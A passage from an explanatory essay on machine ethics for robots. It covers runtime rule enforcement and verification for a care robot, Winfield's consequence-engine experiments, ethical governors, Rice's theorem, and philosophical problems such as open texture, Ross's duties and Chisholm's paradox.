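In the fourth stage, engineers build the checked rules into the robot. Calinescu and colleagues recommend that the training data include labelled examples of obeying and breaking the rules, such as falls with and without assent. They also recommend that separate programs called guardrails monitor events while the robot is running and block or require actions to enforce the rules.

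De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built and tested a system of this kind, called SLEEC@run.time. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. The enforcement software runs alongside the robot's own program in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention, such as whether the patient is exercising.
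2. An enforcer evaluates the rules on these conditions, using a formal model that it can execute directly, and outputs the robot's current obligations. The model also contains thresholds. For example, it counts a room as too warm if the temperature is 26 °C or more.
3. An executor translates each obligation into tasks, and the robot carries these out in place of whatever it had planned.

Because the rules are separate from the robot's program, engineers can replace them without rewriting the program, even while it is running. This could be useful if, for instance, a new patient has different wishes about privacy.

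De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with random conditions, and in every case the software produced the obligation that the rules required. The robot received its obligation an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and within 93 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels less than 10 centimetres in that time. This is fast enough for deciding whether to wake a patient for lunch, but probably not for avoiding a collision.

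They also generated 110 artificial rule sets, with up to 60 rules of 20 clauses each, and ran 5,500 more tests. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadruples it. Evaluation averaged 15 milliseconds for a rule set as large as the biggest of the nine that Feng and colleagues had collected, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

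The perfect score shows less than it may seem to. The conditions were simulated, so the tests did not show whether the robot could recognise a tired or distressed patient. The correct answers also came from the same formal interpretation of the rules that the software used. One of the nine rules shows why this matters. Slightly shortened, it reads:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
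- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected: then encourage her,
- unless she has already been encouraged: then ask her what she wants to do,
- unless the exercises have caused her physical problems: then suspend the session and alert the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues take their interpretation of "unless" from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023), which bases it on a linguistic analysis of such rules. Under this interpretation, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. Suppose a patient does every repetition but hurts her knee. The exception for doing fewer repetitions than expected doesn't apply, so the later exceptions don't count, and the robot shows her the next exercise. Under Calinescu and colleagues' definition, one true exception is enough, so the robot would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and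 colleagues chose the order of the exceptions so that the robot would not interrupt a session just because a patient lacked motivation, and they say that the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems. Still, a nurse who read the rule would probably expect the robot to alert her about the knee injury.

A smaller problem is that conditions are either true or false, so the robot treats a room as comfortable at 25.9 °C and too warm at 26 °C. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. This would suit warmth and distress better than consent, because with consent the robot still has to decide whether it may act.

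De Sanctis and colleagues also interviewed four experts about the rules and made several changes in response. All four were researchers who had published on SLEEC methods, so the interviews are weak evidence of what nurses or patients would think. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which carried out the right obligations. That prototype did not yet implement time limits, so it could not have run ALMI's R2 or R3 as written.

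### Verifying the robot

The last stage is to verify that the robot obeys the rules. In the approach Calinescu and colleagues describe, engineers model the robot's program in RoboChart, a diagram language. A tool translates both the model and the rules into timed processes, and a model checker or theorem prover determines whether the model can ever break a rule. Other tools can then generate the robot's code from the verified model.

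They give an example of a design mistake that this would catch, in which the engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool produces a trace in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the woman falls. It takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to get her assent and call, which exceeds the four minutes R3 allows. The engineers now know which rule the design breaks and how, and can correct it before anyone falls.

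As with the lift, the proof depends on assumptions about the world. It covers the time between the event `HumanOnFloor` and the call. If a table hides the woman from the camera, the event never occurs and R3 never applies, so the robot obeys all its rules without making the call.

### Rules that pass every check

Suppose ALMI's stakeholders had not thought of falls and had written only R1 and R2. Neither rule would be redundant, and the two could not conflict because one concerns meals and the other smoke. Engineers could build a robot that obeys both, verify its model and enforce the rules while it runs, but the robot could still leave the woman on the kitchen floor all night without breaking either rule.

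The check for over-restrictiveness would not find the gap, because the two rules allow the robot to call for help after a fall but do not require it. The check for insufficiency would find it only if somebody had listed "a person is on the floor and the robot calls nobody" as a behaviour to prevent, and someone who had thought of that would probably have written R3 already.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) states that verification requires precise, consistent and complete requirements, but that what is obviously reasonable to people is very hard to write down this way. SLEEC tools help considerably with precision and consistency, but completeness still depends on what the stakeholders think of. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to say when a rule set is sufficient, and they call for better methods of deliberation, including formal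 criteria for when to stop.

The tools also do not show whether R3 is a good rule. One stakeholder may think the robot should respect a refusal for much longer than four minutes, and another that it should call at once if the woman is over eighty. Either version could pass the same checks once its conflict with R2 was fixed, and the robot would follow whichever one the stakeholders chose.

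## Can a robot work out the consequences of its actions and choose the ethical one?

One way to avoid gaps such as a missing rule about falls is to have the robot predict how each possible action would affect the people around it, then pick the one that leads to the least harm. People still have to define harm, but they don't have to write a rule for every way it can happen.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, once wrote in an introductory book that robots cannot be ethical. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he said he had changed his mind, and he outlined a robot with an internal simulator. *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), by Winfield, Blum and Liu, describes the version they went on to build. They call its central part a consequence engine.

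### How a consequence engine works

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, the program that steers it towards its goal. The controller also works without the engine, but then the robot cannot compare the results of different actions in advance. Several times a minute or more, the engine goes through these steps:

1. It reads the current positions and headings of the robot and the people, and the position of any hazard.
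2. It lists the actions that the robot could take next.
3. It simulates each action, using a model of the robot and its surroundings, including the people.
4. It scores how dangerous the predicted outcome is for each party.
5. It applies a short piece of logic to the scores, which rules out some actions or ranks them.
6. It passes the result to the controller, which carries out one of the remaining actions.

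Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. They score a safe outcome as 0, a low-speed collision as 4, and a fall into the hole as 10.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
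| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If every action has the same score for the person, as happens when she will fall whatever the robot does, the robot considers only its own safety. Otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest score for her. Here it goes ahead right and accepts a collision, although it could have stayed perfectly safe by standing still.

This resembles Asimov's First Law, including its clause on inaction. Winfield and colleagues call the robot "minimally ethical" and do not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

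### Keeping a proxy human out of a hole

Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in their experiments, with no human participants. One robot had a consequence engine, and another served as a "proxy human". The proxy drove straight ahead and steered away from obstacles, but it could not detect the hole, a virtual square with sides of 60 centimetres in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres.

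The robot with the engine relied on outside help. A camera system tracked both robots, so the engine did not have to work out their positions from the robot's own sensors. The simulator was too demanding for the robot's computer, so it ran on a laptop that sent the results by Wi-Fi. The researchers had also programmed the arena's layout into the simulator, so the robot could not have responded if somebody had moved the hole.

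The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine began a new cycle every half second. It could therefore simulate about 300 seconds of events in each cycle, enough to simulate the next 10 seconds for each of 30 actions. Each action was a move to a different point on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal.

Alone in the arena, the robot always avoided the hole. When one proxy human headed for the hole, the robot left its route and drove into the proxy's path. The proxy's obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and the robot continued to its goal. This worked in every run Winfield and colleagues report. The engine predicted that the proxy would continue in a straight line at the same speed, which was not quite true. But it made a new prediction from the actual positions every half second, so the errors shrank as the robots approached each other.

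The rescue depended on a reflex the researchers had given the proxy. A person might instead step over a small robot and walk into the hole.

### Asimov's Laws on a humanoid robot

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) applied the idea to NAO robots, small humanoids that can walk, speak and recognise speech. A second NAO stood in for the human. Two tables marked locations A and B in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, and the researchers declared one location dangerous.

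About once a second, the robot inferred from the direction of the proxy's gaze which table it was walking to. It then considered at most five actions: going to A, going to B, or going to one of three points on the proxy's predicted path. It discarded any point that the proxy would reach first. For the remaining actions, it predicted where both robots would end up and calculated the safety of each as

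safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

where *d* is the distance in metres from the danger. The value is below 0.1 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres and above 0.9 at half a metre.

If an action left the proxy human with a safety of 0.75 or less, which in this formula means within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the action's score was that safety value alone. Otherwise, the score depended on the robot's own safety and went up if the action carried out an order or down if it disobeyed one. The robot changed course only if the best action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that small measurement errors would not make it switch back and forth.

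The researchers ran four experiments of five trials each. They used the same program throughout and changed only the robots' goals, the order and the dangerous location.

| Danger | Proxy human | Order to the robot | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Stood still | None | Gave up its goal, B, and went to A |
| B | Stood still | Go to B | Went to B |
| A | Walked to A | None | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |
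| A | Walked to A | Go to B | Stopped the proxy first, then obeyed |

The results follow Asimov's ranking, which puts human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's survival. The test was easy in one respect, because the robot could walk at 8 centimetres per second and the proxy at only 3, both slower than most people can walk.

The robot's behaviour also depends on a few lines of scoring code. In a survey of the field, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) calls the robot's sense of ethics "extremely fragile" because a typing error in these lines could reverse its priorities. He sees no way to detect such errors except through careful and expensive experiments.

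Experiments like these were rare. Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only two earlier projects that had given physical robots ethical principles, and the e-puck study was one of them. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, later found 49 papers on 48 ethical machines, but some of those machines existed only as detailed descriptions.

### Two people in danger

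Winfield and colleagues also gave the e-puck a dilemma. Two proxy humans started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it together. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time. It saved neither in the other 14 or so runs.

The engine gave equal weight to both proxies, so the robot tried to reach both and lost the time it needed to reach either. Its successes were partly luck, because the proxies never started at exactly the same place and moment, and the engine sometimes detected danger to one first and sent the robot there. If enough time remained, the robot also saved the other.

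*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports similar behaviour from the NAO. In three of five trials, it first moved towards one proxy human and then turned to the other. Winfield called the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributed this partly to the engine, which re-evaluated every action once a second.

A rule for choosing between the proxies would have broken the tie. Winfield and colleagues left it out because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics, not engineering. This is reasonable when the question is whom to save, but less convincing as a reason to leave the robot indecisive, since few people would object to a rule that it must finish one rescue before starting another if the alternative is that both people fall.

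### Proving that the engine chooses as intended

Experiments cover only the situations that somebody sets up. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) therefore rewrites the engine in a small language that a model checker can analyse. The new version lists the parties in order of priority, with humans before robots. It adds up the danger scores for all the humans under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then repeats this for the robot, and the controller chooses the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

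The model checker needed a finite number of states, so the researchers replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step. Two simulated humans each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because a human could fall in when the hole lay between the robot and that human and the robot could not get past it in time. They did prove the weaker property that a human does not fall in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human.

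This held for both humans, which surprised the researchers at first, since a robot should not be able to save two people at once. But whenever both were in danger, the hole blocked the way to the second human, so the condition about a safe path was false. A probabilistic model checker then calculated that the first human never fell in, while the second did with a probability of about 72 per cent. The second human fell in so often because the robot first went to the safe square closest to its goal, which was the far corner, and often could not reach the human from there.

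Dennis and colleagues also proved a more general result about the engine on its own. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the model checker examined every one. It confirmed that the engine never selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole unless it predicts the same for every other action. The researchers proved similar statements about the less serious outcomes.

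This proof does not depend on the grid, so it is better evidence that engineers can verify an ethical choice. It shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly to its predictions, but not that the predictions are true. It also does not cover the e-pucks, whose program scored actions with a different formula.

Dennis and colleagues list several limits of their engine:

- Its priorities are fixed. Any harm to a human, however slight, outweighs any harm to the robot, so the robot may not come a little too close to someone even to avoid its own destruction.
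- It does not take context into account. An outcome is equally bad in all circumstances, which the researchers expect to cause trouble in homes, where privacy competes with the duty to report problems.
- It looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that a harmless move will leave the robot with nothing but bad options afterwards.
- It relies on the simulator for its predictions and on people for its priorities.

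Adding up the scores creates another problem. In the hole example, three people in low-speed collisions score a total of 12, while one person falling into the hole scores 10. The engine would therefore let one person fall to spare three people a bump, unless somebody chose different scores.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues kept the internal simulation and put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer, so that engineers can inspect and verify the reasoning.

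### Governors that forbid actions

A robot can also check a planned action against fixed constraints instead of ranking the possible outcomes. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots. The robot's controller makes a plan, and the governor blocks the plan if it violates the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement.

Arkin's constraints include prohibitions and obligations. A lethal action must break no prohibition, and at least one obligation must require it. If no obligation applies, the robot does not fire. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a weapon but not for a care robot, because it would leave the woman on the floor. A consequence engine treats doing nothing as one more action and scores its consequences.

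Nallur points out that a system that satisfies a constraint is mathematically certain never to enter the forbidden state. The robot can also report which constraint stopped it. However, he doubts that anyone can write constraints for some of the most important principles of war, which require attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets and to keep the harm they cause proportionate to the military objective. He says no known governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality.

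Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replaced the hand-written constraints with a trained language model. Their governor for robot arms reads a description of a task in ordinary English. DistilBERT, a small language model, estimates the probability *p* that the task is unethical, and the program turns this into a risk score:

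risk = 0.6 *p* + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance)

If the risk reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. The uncertainty term is highest when the model gives "acceptable" and "unacceptable" equal probability, and the variance term is highest when it gives all the probability to one of them, so one term rises as the other falls. With only two classes, the risk always rises with *p*, so any threshold on the risk is equivalent to some threshold on *p* alone, and the formula adds very little to the model's estimate.

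The researchers trained the model on ETHICS, a public collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and held back a fifth of the examples for testing. The governor classified about 73 per cent of these correctly. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable examples and missed 419 unacceptable ones, almost a third of all the unacceptable examples. During training, the model's error on new examples roughly tripled while its error on those it was trained on fell almost to zero, a sign that it was memorising the training examples.

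The researchers call the governor a conservative safety filter, but such a filter should miss fewer dangers than this one does, even if it raises more false alarms. They also tested it on simulated task descriptions for a robot arm and report that tasks involving physical harm received high scores, but they give no separate accuracy figures for these. The governor takes only a sentence as input, so it cannot detect a child standing next to the arm. The researchers plan to add cameras and sensors to detect nearby people.

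### Predicting people

A consequence engine can take the child into account if it can predict what the child will do. Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part of their design, but they argue that it only has to be as detailed as the robot's job requires. Their examples include RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her out of bed.

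Very simple models can be enough to avoid collisions. In another experiment that Winfield describes, an e-puck robot with a consequence engine drove along a corridor among five other robots that moved at random. Its model predicted that each of them would go straight until it met an obstacle. With the engine, no other robot came within the e-puck's safety distance, and the e-puck travelled only slightly further than it did without the engine.

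Prediction becomes harder when the other party is also predicting. The researchers had two robots with identical engines drive towards each other. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the other, both turned to the same side at once because each engine had predicted that the other robot would go straight on. They then dodged from side to side, like people trying to pass on a narrow pavement.

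People also know things a robot cannot see. In some of Winfield's experiments, the robot called out "danger!" to the proxy human. If the proxy answered "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. This respects the choice of someone who knows the risk, but it makes the robot's prediction depend on one phrase.

### Looking further ahead

The e-puck's engine predicted 10 seconds ahead, but many harms take longer to appear. A care robot with that limit would predict no harm from bringing sweets to a woman with diabetes whenever she asks. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, imagine a killer robot that arranges for its victim to die a week later. If only immediate effects count, the robot has done nothing wrong. They ask whether the limit should be a month or a year, and note that a robot's own later actions make its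 predictions less certain.

Looking further ahead quickly becomes expensive. The e-puck's engine needed half a second to simulate 30 actions. To look two actions ahead, it would have to follow each of the 30 with another 30, which makes 900 sequences. At the same speed, the time needed grows as follows:

| Actions ahead | Sequences | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 900 | 16 seconds |
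| 3 | 27,000 | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 810,000 | 4 hours |

A computer 30 times as fast would let the robot plan only one more action ahead. Uncertainty about what people will do multiplies the work again. If each of two people might do any of three things, the engine has to simulate nine cases for every action.

A cleverer program can skip many of these sequences, but this has limits. Nallur cites work by Mundhenk and others showing that the correct behaviour can be infeasible to compute, even for agents that can only partly observe their surroundings and partly foresee the future.

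Engineers can reduce the computation by having the robot consider fewer actions. Vanderelst and Winfield defend their short list by citing evidence that people compare only two or three strategies at a time. But the robot can choose only from the list. Their NAO robot could save the proxy human by blocking its path. If the path was too far away, the robot could not shout a warning unless somebody had added shouting to the list.

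### Can a program check whether another program is harmful?

Some researchers argue that there is also a limit no computer can overcome, however fast it is. Génova and colleagues report that Manuel Alfonseca and others used Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to argue that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm humans.

No checker can always determine correctly whether a robot's program will ever harm someone. If such a checker existed, we could give it a program that runs a harmless calculation, such as a search for an exception to an unproven conjecture in arithmetic, and pushes the nearest person over if the calculation ever finishes. This program harms someone if and only if the calculation finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether any given calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program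 can do that for every calculation. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The theorem is about a single checker that must be right about all possible programs, with no limit on how long they run. Engineers rarely need such a checker. If a program and the model of its surroundings have a finite number of states, a model checker can in principle visit them all, as it did with the five-by-five grid. Engineers can also set a time limit. Even if nobody knows whether a calculation will ever finish, running it for 10 seconds shows whether it finishes in that time. A checker may also return "don't know", in which case engineers can reject the program and write a simpler one.

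The argument applies more strongly to the systems that Alfonseca and others had in mind, superintelligent machines that might run any program. A care robot that wrote its own programs would raise a milder version of the problem, and its engineers would have to restrict what it could write or check each new program before it ran. For a robot with a fixed program, the size of the search is usually a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. The checker also needs a definition of harm that it can test in every state. On the grid, harm meant that a human was in the same square as the hole.

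## Why is "act ethically" hard to state as a requirement?

Harm is harder to define in a house than on a grid, because it may be a bruise, a missed dose of medicine or a secret revealed. A requirement to act ethically relies on many terms as broad as "harm". It also has to cover conflicting duties, what a robot should do after something goes wrong, and people's disagreements about ethics.

### Vehicles in the park

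Lawyers have long worked with rules that contain vague words. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because the deduction would need a premise such as "roller skates are vehicles", and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

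*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's later book *The Concept of Law*, uses the term "open texture" for this feature of general rules. Hart gives two reasons why a longer definition, which an engineer would naturally try, cannot fully remove it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they never considered. Suppose they define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, without thinking of a child's electric car. The definition covers the toy, even though nobody has weighed the child's fun against the quiet of the park.

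The borderline cases of a rule are easy to overlook when a robot applies it. Suppose a care robot must not enter the bathroom while someone is using it. If the woman it looks after is brushing her teeth with the door open, a human carer might hesitate over whether the rule applies. The robot's program will set `bathroomInUse` to true or false and carry on. The case is still borderline, but whoever wrote or trained the classifier has already decided it, perhaps without noticing.

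The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that a rule's application could be doubtful even in its core cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. The bathroom rule has the same problem. If the woman has collapsed in the shower, she is in the bathroom, but a rule meant to protect her privacy should not keep help away from her.

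Hart partly answers this by pointing out that the difficulty varies from one kind of conduct to another. A rule against killing works well because very few circumstances change our view of a killing, and we can list the main ones, such as self-defence. What counts as careful driving depends on so many things that the law requires "reasonable care" and leaves courts to decide afterwards what that meant. A robot needs the answer before it acts, so engineers will do best with conduct of the first kind. "Do not press on anyone's throat" is close to being a rule of that kind, whereas "treat her with respect" is far from it.

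### Making "harm" exact for a planning program

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to give part of Asimov's First Law an exact meaning. They worked with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. Their main example was a "softbot", a robot made only of software, which manages files on a computer. They defined two kinds of condition that a person can impose on the planner's actions, and did not try to define harm in general.

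Let W₀ be the state of the world when the program receives an order, and let W₁ to Wₙ be the states after each of its *n* actions.

- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C is true of something in W₀, it must remain true of it in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- **restore(C)**: if C is true of something in W₀, it must be true of it again in Wₙ, unless the order itself requires otherwise.

A dont-disturb condition overrides orders, so the program must refuse any order that it cannot carry out without violating the condition. Orders override restore conditions. For example, the program may decompress old mail to search it and must compress it again afterwards, but it would not refuse an order just because one file had to stay decompressed.

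Suppose someone orders the program to free some disk space, and it must not disturb the condition that each file is on the disk or has a copy on tape. The planner considers deleting `paper.tex`. Before adding this action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with the condition. If the file has no copy on tape, deleting it would make the condition false, so the planner can look for another way to free space or add a step that copies the file to tape first. This check is quick because its time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition.

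Weld and Etzioni note that dont-disturb conditions can never contradict one another, unlike the rules in which Feng and colleagues' checker found so many conflicts. This is because a program that does nothing satisfies all of them, which is also the definition's main weakness. If the woman is already on the kitchen floor when the robot receives its order, she is on the floor in W₀, so a robot that drives around her still satisfies the conditions.

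The researchers knew they had left out the First Law's clause on inaction. They considered extending their conditions to what people do, so that the program would stop a person from deleting the last copy of a file. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. The program might tidy up while somebody was still working, or neglect its orders because it was always looking for dangers to prevent.

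They also left out resources that a task legitimately uses up, such as the eggs for an omelette, where the question is how many to break. Their program also could not accept a small harm to avoid a larger one. They assumed that the program has complete and correct information about W₀, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the predicted effects. These assumptions are nearly true of a computer's files if nobody else is using them, but not of a kitchen.

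The idea of leaving something as it was can be stated exactly. But a person still has to list the conditions that matter, and that is much easier for files than for people.

### Conflicting duties and arbitrary weights

Defining the words clearly would not remove conflicts between duties. Suppose the care robot has promised the woman not to mention a minor fall, and her daughter then asks whether her mother is well. Keeping the promise, telling the truth and protecting the woman's health may require different answers.

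The British philosopher W. D. Ross called considerations like these prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is what a person ought to do if nothing else in the situation matters morally. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) rejected the view that an act is right only because of how much good it produces. His list of duties, which he did not claim was complete, includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. When two duties conflict, only one can be the person's actual duty, and Ross gave no formula for finding it. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, which quotes his book, a person has to study the situation until she forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing than the others.

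Engineers can program Ross's list, but they also have to specify how to decide between conflicting duties, which he left to judgement. They can use a fixed ranking, like Drechsler and Plump's, but then a trivial matter at a high level always takes priority over a serious one below it. Or they can give each consideration a weight and add everything up. Génova and colleagues describe a child-care robot that must weigh the child's pleasure, education and health when choosing between play and a sweet. They write that programmers typically combine such factors using "rather *arbitrary coefficients*".

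A small example with invented scores shows how much depends on these coefficients.

| Option | Pleasure | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Playing outside | 6 | 7 |
| Eating a sweet | 9 | 2 |

Let *w* be the weight of pleasure and 1 − *w* the weight of health. Playing scores 7 − *w* and the sweet scores 2 + 7*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.625, so a robot with a weight of 0.6 sends the child outside, while one with a weight of 0.65 gives the child the sweet. No instrument can measure the correct value of *w*. The scores in the table have the same problem, since somebody had to decide that a sweet is worth 9 points of pleasure.

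This is a smaller problem if the designers only need a range. Parents who cannot name an exact weight may still agree that it lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and playing is the best choice at every weight in that range. If one option is better in every respect, the weights don't matter. The robot could calculate whether its answer changes within the range and ask a parent if it does.

A weighted score has a further problem if some values do not lie on a common scale. Suppose the woman is choosing between staying at home, with her garden and some risk of another fall, and moving to a care home, where she would be safer. She thinks neither is better. The care home then offers one extra visiting hour a week. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra hour would make the care home better. If she still thinks neither is better, they were not equal before. Some philosophers conclude that such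 options are incomparable. A single score cannot represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. A robot that advised her by comparing scores would therefore wrongly tell her that one option is better or that they are exactly equal.

### After the car has hit someone

A requirement should also cover what a robot must do after it has done something wrong. Philosophers call these duties contrary-to-duty obligations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, they have proved difficult to express satisfactorily in logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example of the problem in 1963. Here is a version with a self-driving car, where O means "it ought to be that", *h* means that the car hits someone and *d* means that it drives on.

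| | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car ought not to hit anyone. | O(not *h*) |
| 2 | It ought to be that, if the car hits no one, it drives on. | O(not *h* → *d*) |
| 3 | If the car hits someone, it ought to stop. | *h* → O(not *d*) |
| 4 | The car has hit someone. | *h* |

Most people would find these four statements perfectly consistent. The formulas follow the pattern that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes as the most natural one in standard deontic logic, a widely studied logic of obligation. In that logic they lead to a contradiction:

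1. If A ought to be the case, and it ought to be that A implies B, then B ought to be the case. So lines 1 and 2 give O(*d*): the car ought to drive on.
2. Lines 3 and 4 give O(not *d*) by ordinary reasoning: the car ought to stop.
3. Standard deontic logic does not allow something and its opposite both to be obligatory, so the four lines cannot all be true.

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could prove that the car ought to do anything at all.

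Rewriting line 3 to match line 2, as O(*h* → not *d*), removes the contradiction but makes the line useless. In this logic, "if *h*, then anything" is true whenever *h* is false. So the rule that the car ought not to hit anyone already implies "it ought to be that, if the car hits someone, it stops", but it also implies "it ought to be that, if the car hits someone, it drives on".

The trouble arises because the logic says something ought to be the case if it is true in every ideal world. In an ideal world the car hits no one, so ideal worlds contain no information about what to do after a collision. A common fix is to make each obligation relative to a circumstance. O(*d* | not *h*) means that the car drives on in the best worlds where it hits no one, and O(not *d* | *h*) means that it stops in the best worlds where it hits someone. Both can be true at once, and only the second applies after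 a collision. *On Chisholm's paradox* similarly concludes that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can still reach from where we are.

Logicians have not agreed on how to resolve the paradox. Thomason, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, and a co-author argue that it has no definitive solution because it combines several separate problems, including how to formalise conditional obligations and how context affects unconditional ones.

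This is probably the most manageable of the difficulties for engineers. A programmer can write "if the car has hit someone, stop" without any theory of ideal worlds, and rules with triggers, such as those for ALMI, work in much the same way. The paradox matters when engineers want to prove things about a robot's duties, because they need a logic that can express duties after a failure. The paradox also points to a common omission, since a requirement that describes only good behaviour gives the care robot no guidance after it has dropped a glass or given the woman the wrong pill.

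### Can anyone write good judgement down?

A better list of rules might resolve the difficulties so far, but the philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no list could fully capture a good person's view of how to live. However carefully someone wrote the rules, he thought, a case would eventually come up in which applying them mechanically would be wrong, and a good person would recognise this without consulting another rule. Philosophers call this the claim that morality is not codifiable.

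In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this argument against autonomous weapons: moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, machines can only follow rules, and so machines cannot make moral judgements as people do. Génova and colleagues make the related claim that virtue ethics is hard to turn into rules or calculations, and say this is why research on machine ethics has relied mainly on theories of duties and consequences.

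The weak point of the argument is that "rules" can mean two things. McDowell meant principles that a person could state and apply. A neural network also follows rules, in the sense that its program and numerical weights determine each output, but nobody could read those weights as a moral code. Even if no set of principles that a person could state captures good judgement, some program might still reach the same verdicts as a good person. Ruling that out would require showing that good judgement is not computable, which is a much stronger claim. Whether a robot could learn such verdicts from examples is a separate question.

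Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argued that a machine that reached the right verdicts would still not act for the right reasons. Like the earlier objection about motives, this argument does not count against specifying what the machine does.

McDowell's claim also seems to matter less for a robot with one narrow job. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the book he wrote with Wendell Wallach, the philosopher Colin Allen uses the term "operational morality" for machines whose designers make the moral decisions in advance. This approach suits machines with few options in fairly closed environments, because the designers may be able to anticipate each situation and specify the right action.

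A hospital might use a cart to carry linen between its laundry and its wards, along a service corridor that only trained staff may enter. The cart can move, slow down or stop. Its rules might be to give way to people, to stop if anyone touches it and to leave the fire doors clear. Good judgement might sometimes require breaking a rule. For example, if the cart is blocking a stretcher when a nurse brushes against it, it may need to keep moving. McDowell would be right that the rules do not capture everything a thoughtful porter knows. But the hospital only needs a cart whose occasional mistakes are minor and easy for staff to correct, and rules can probably achieve that.

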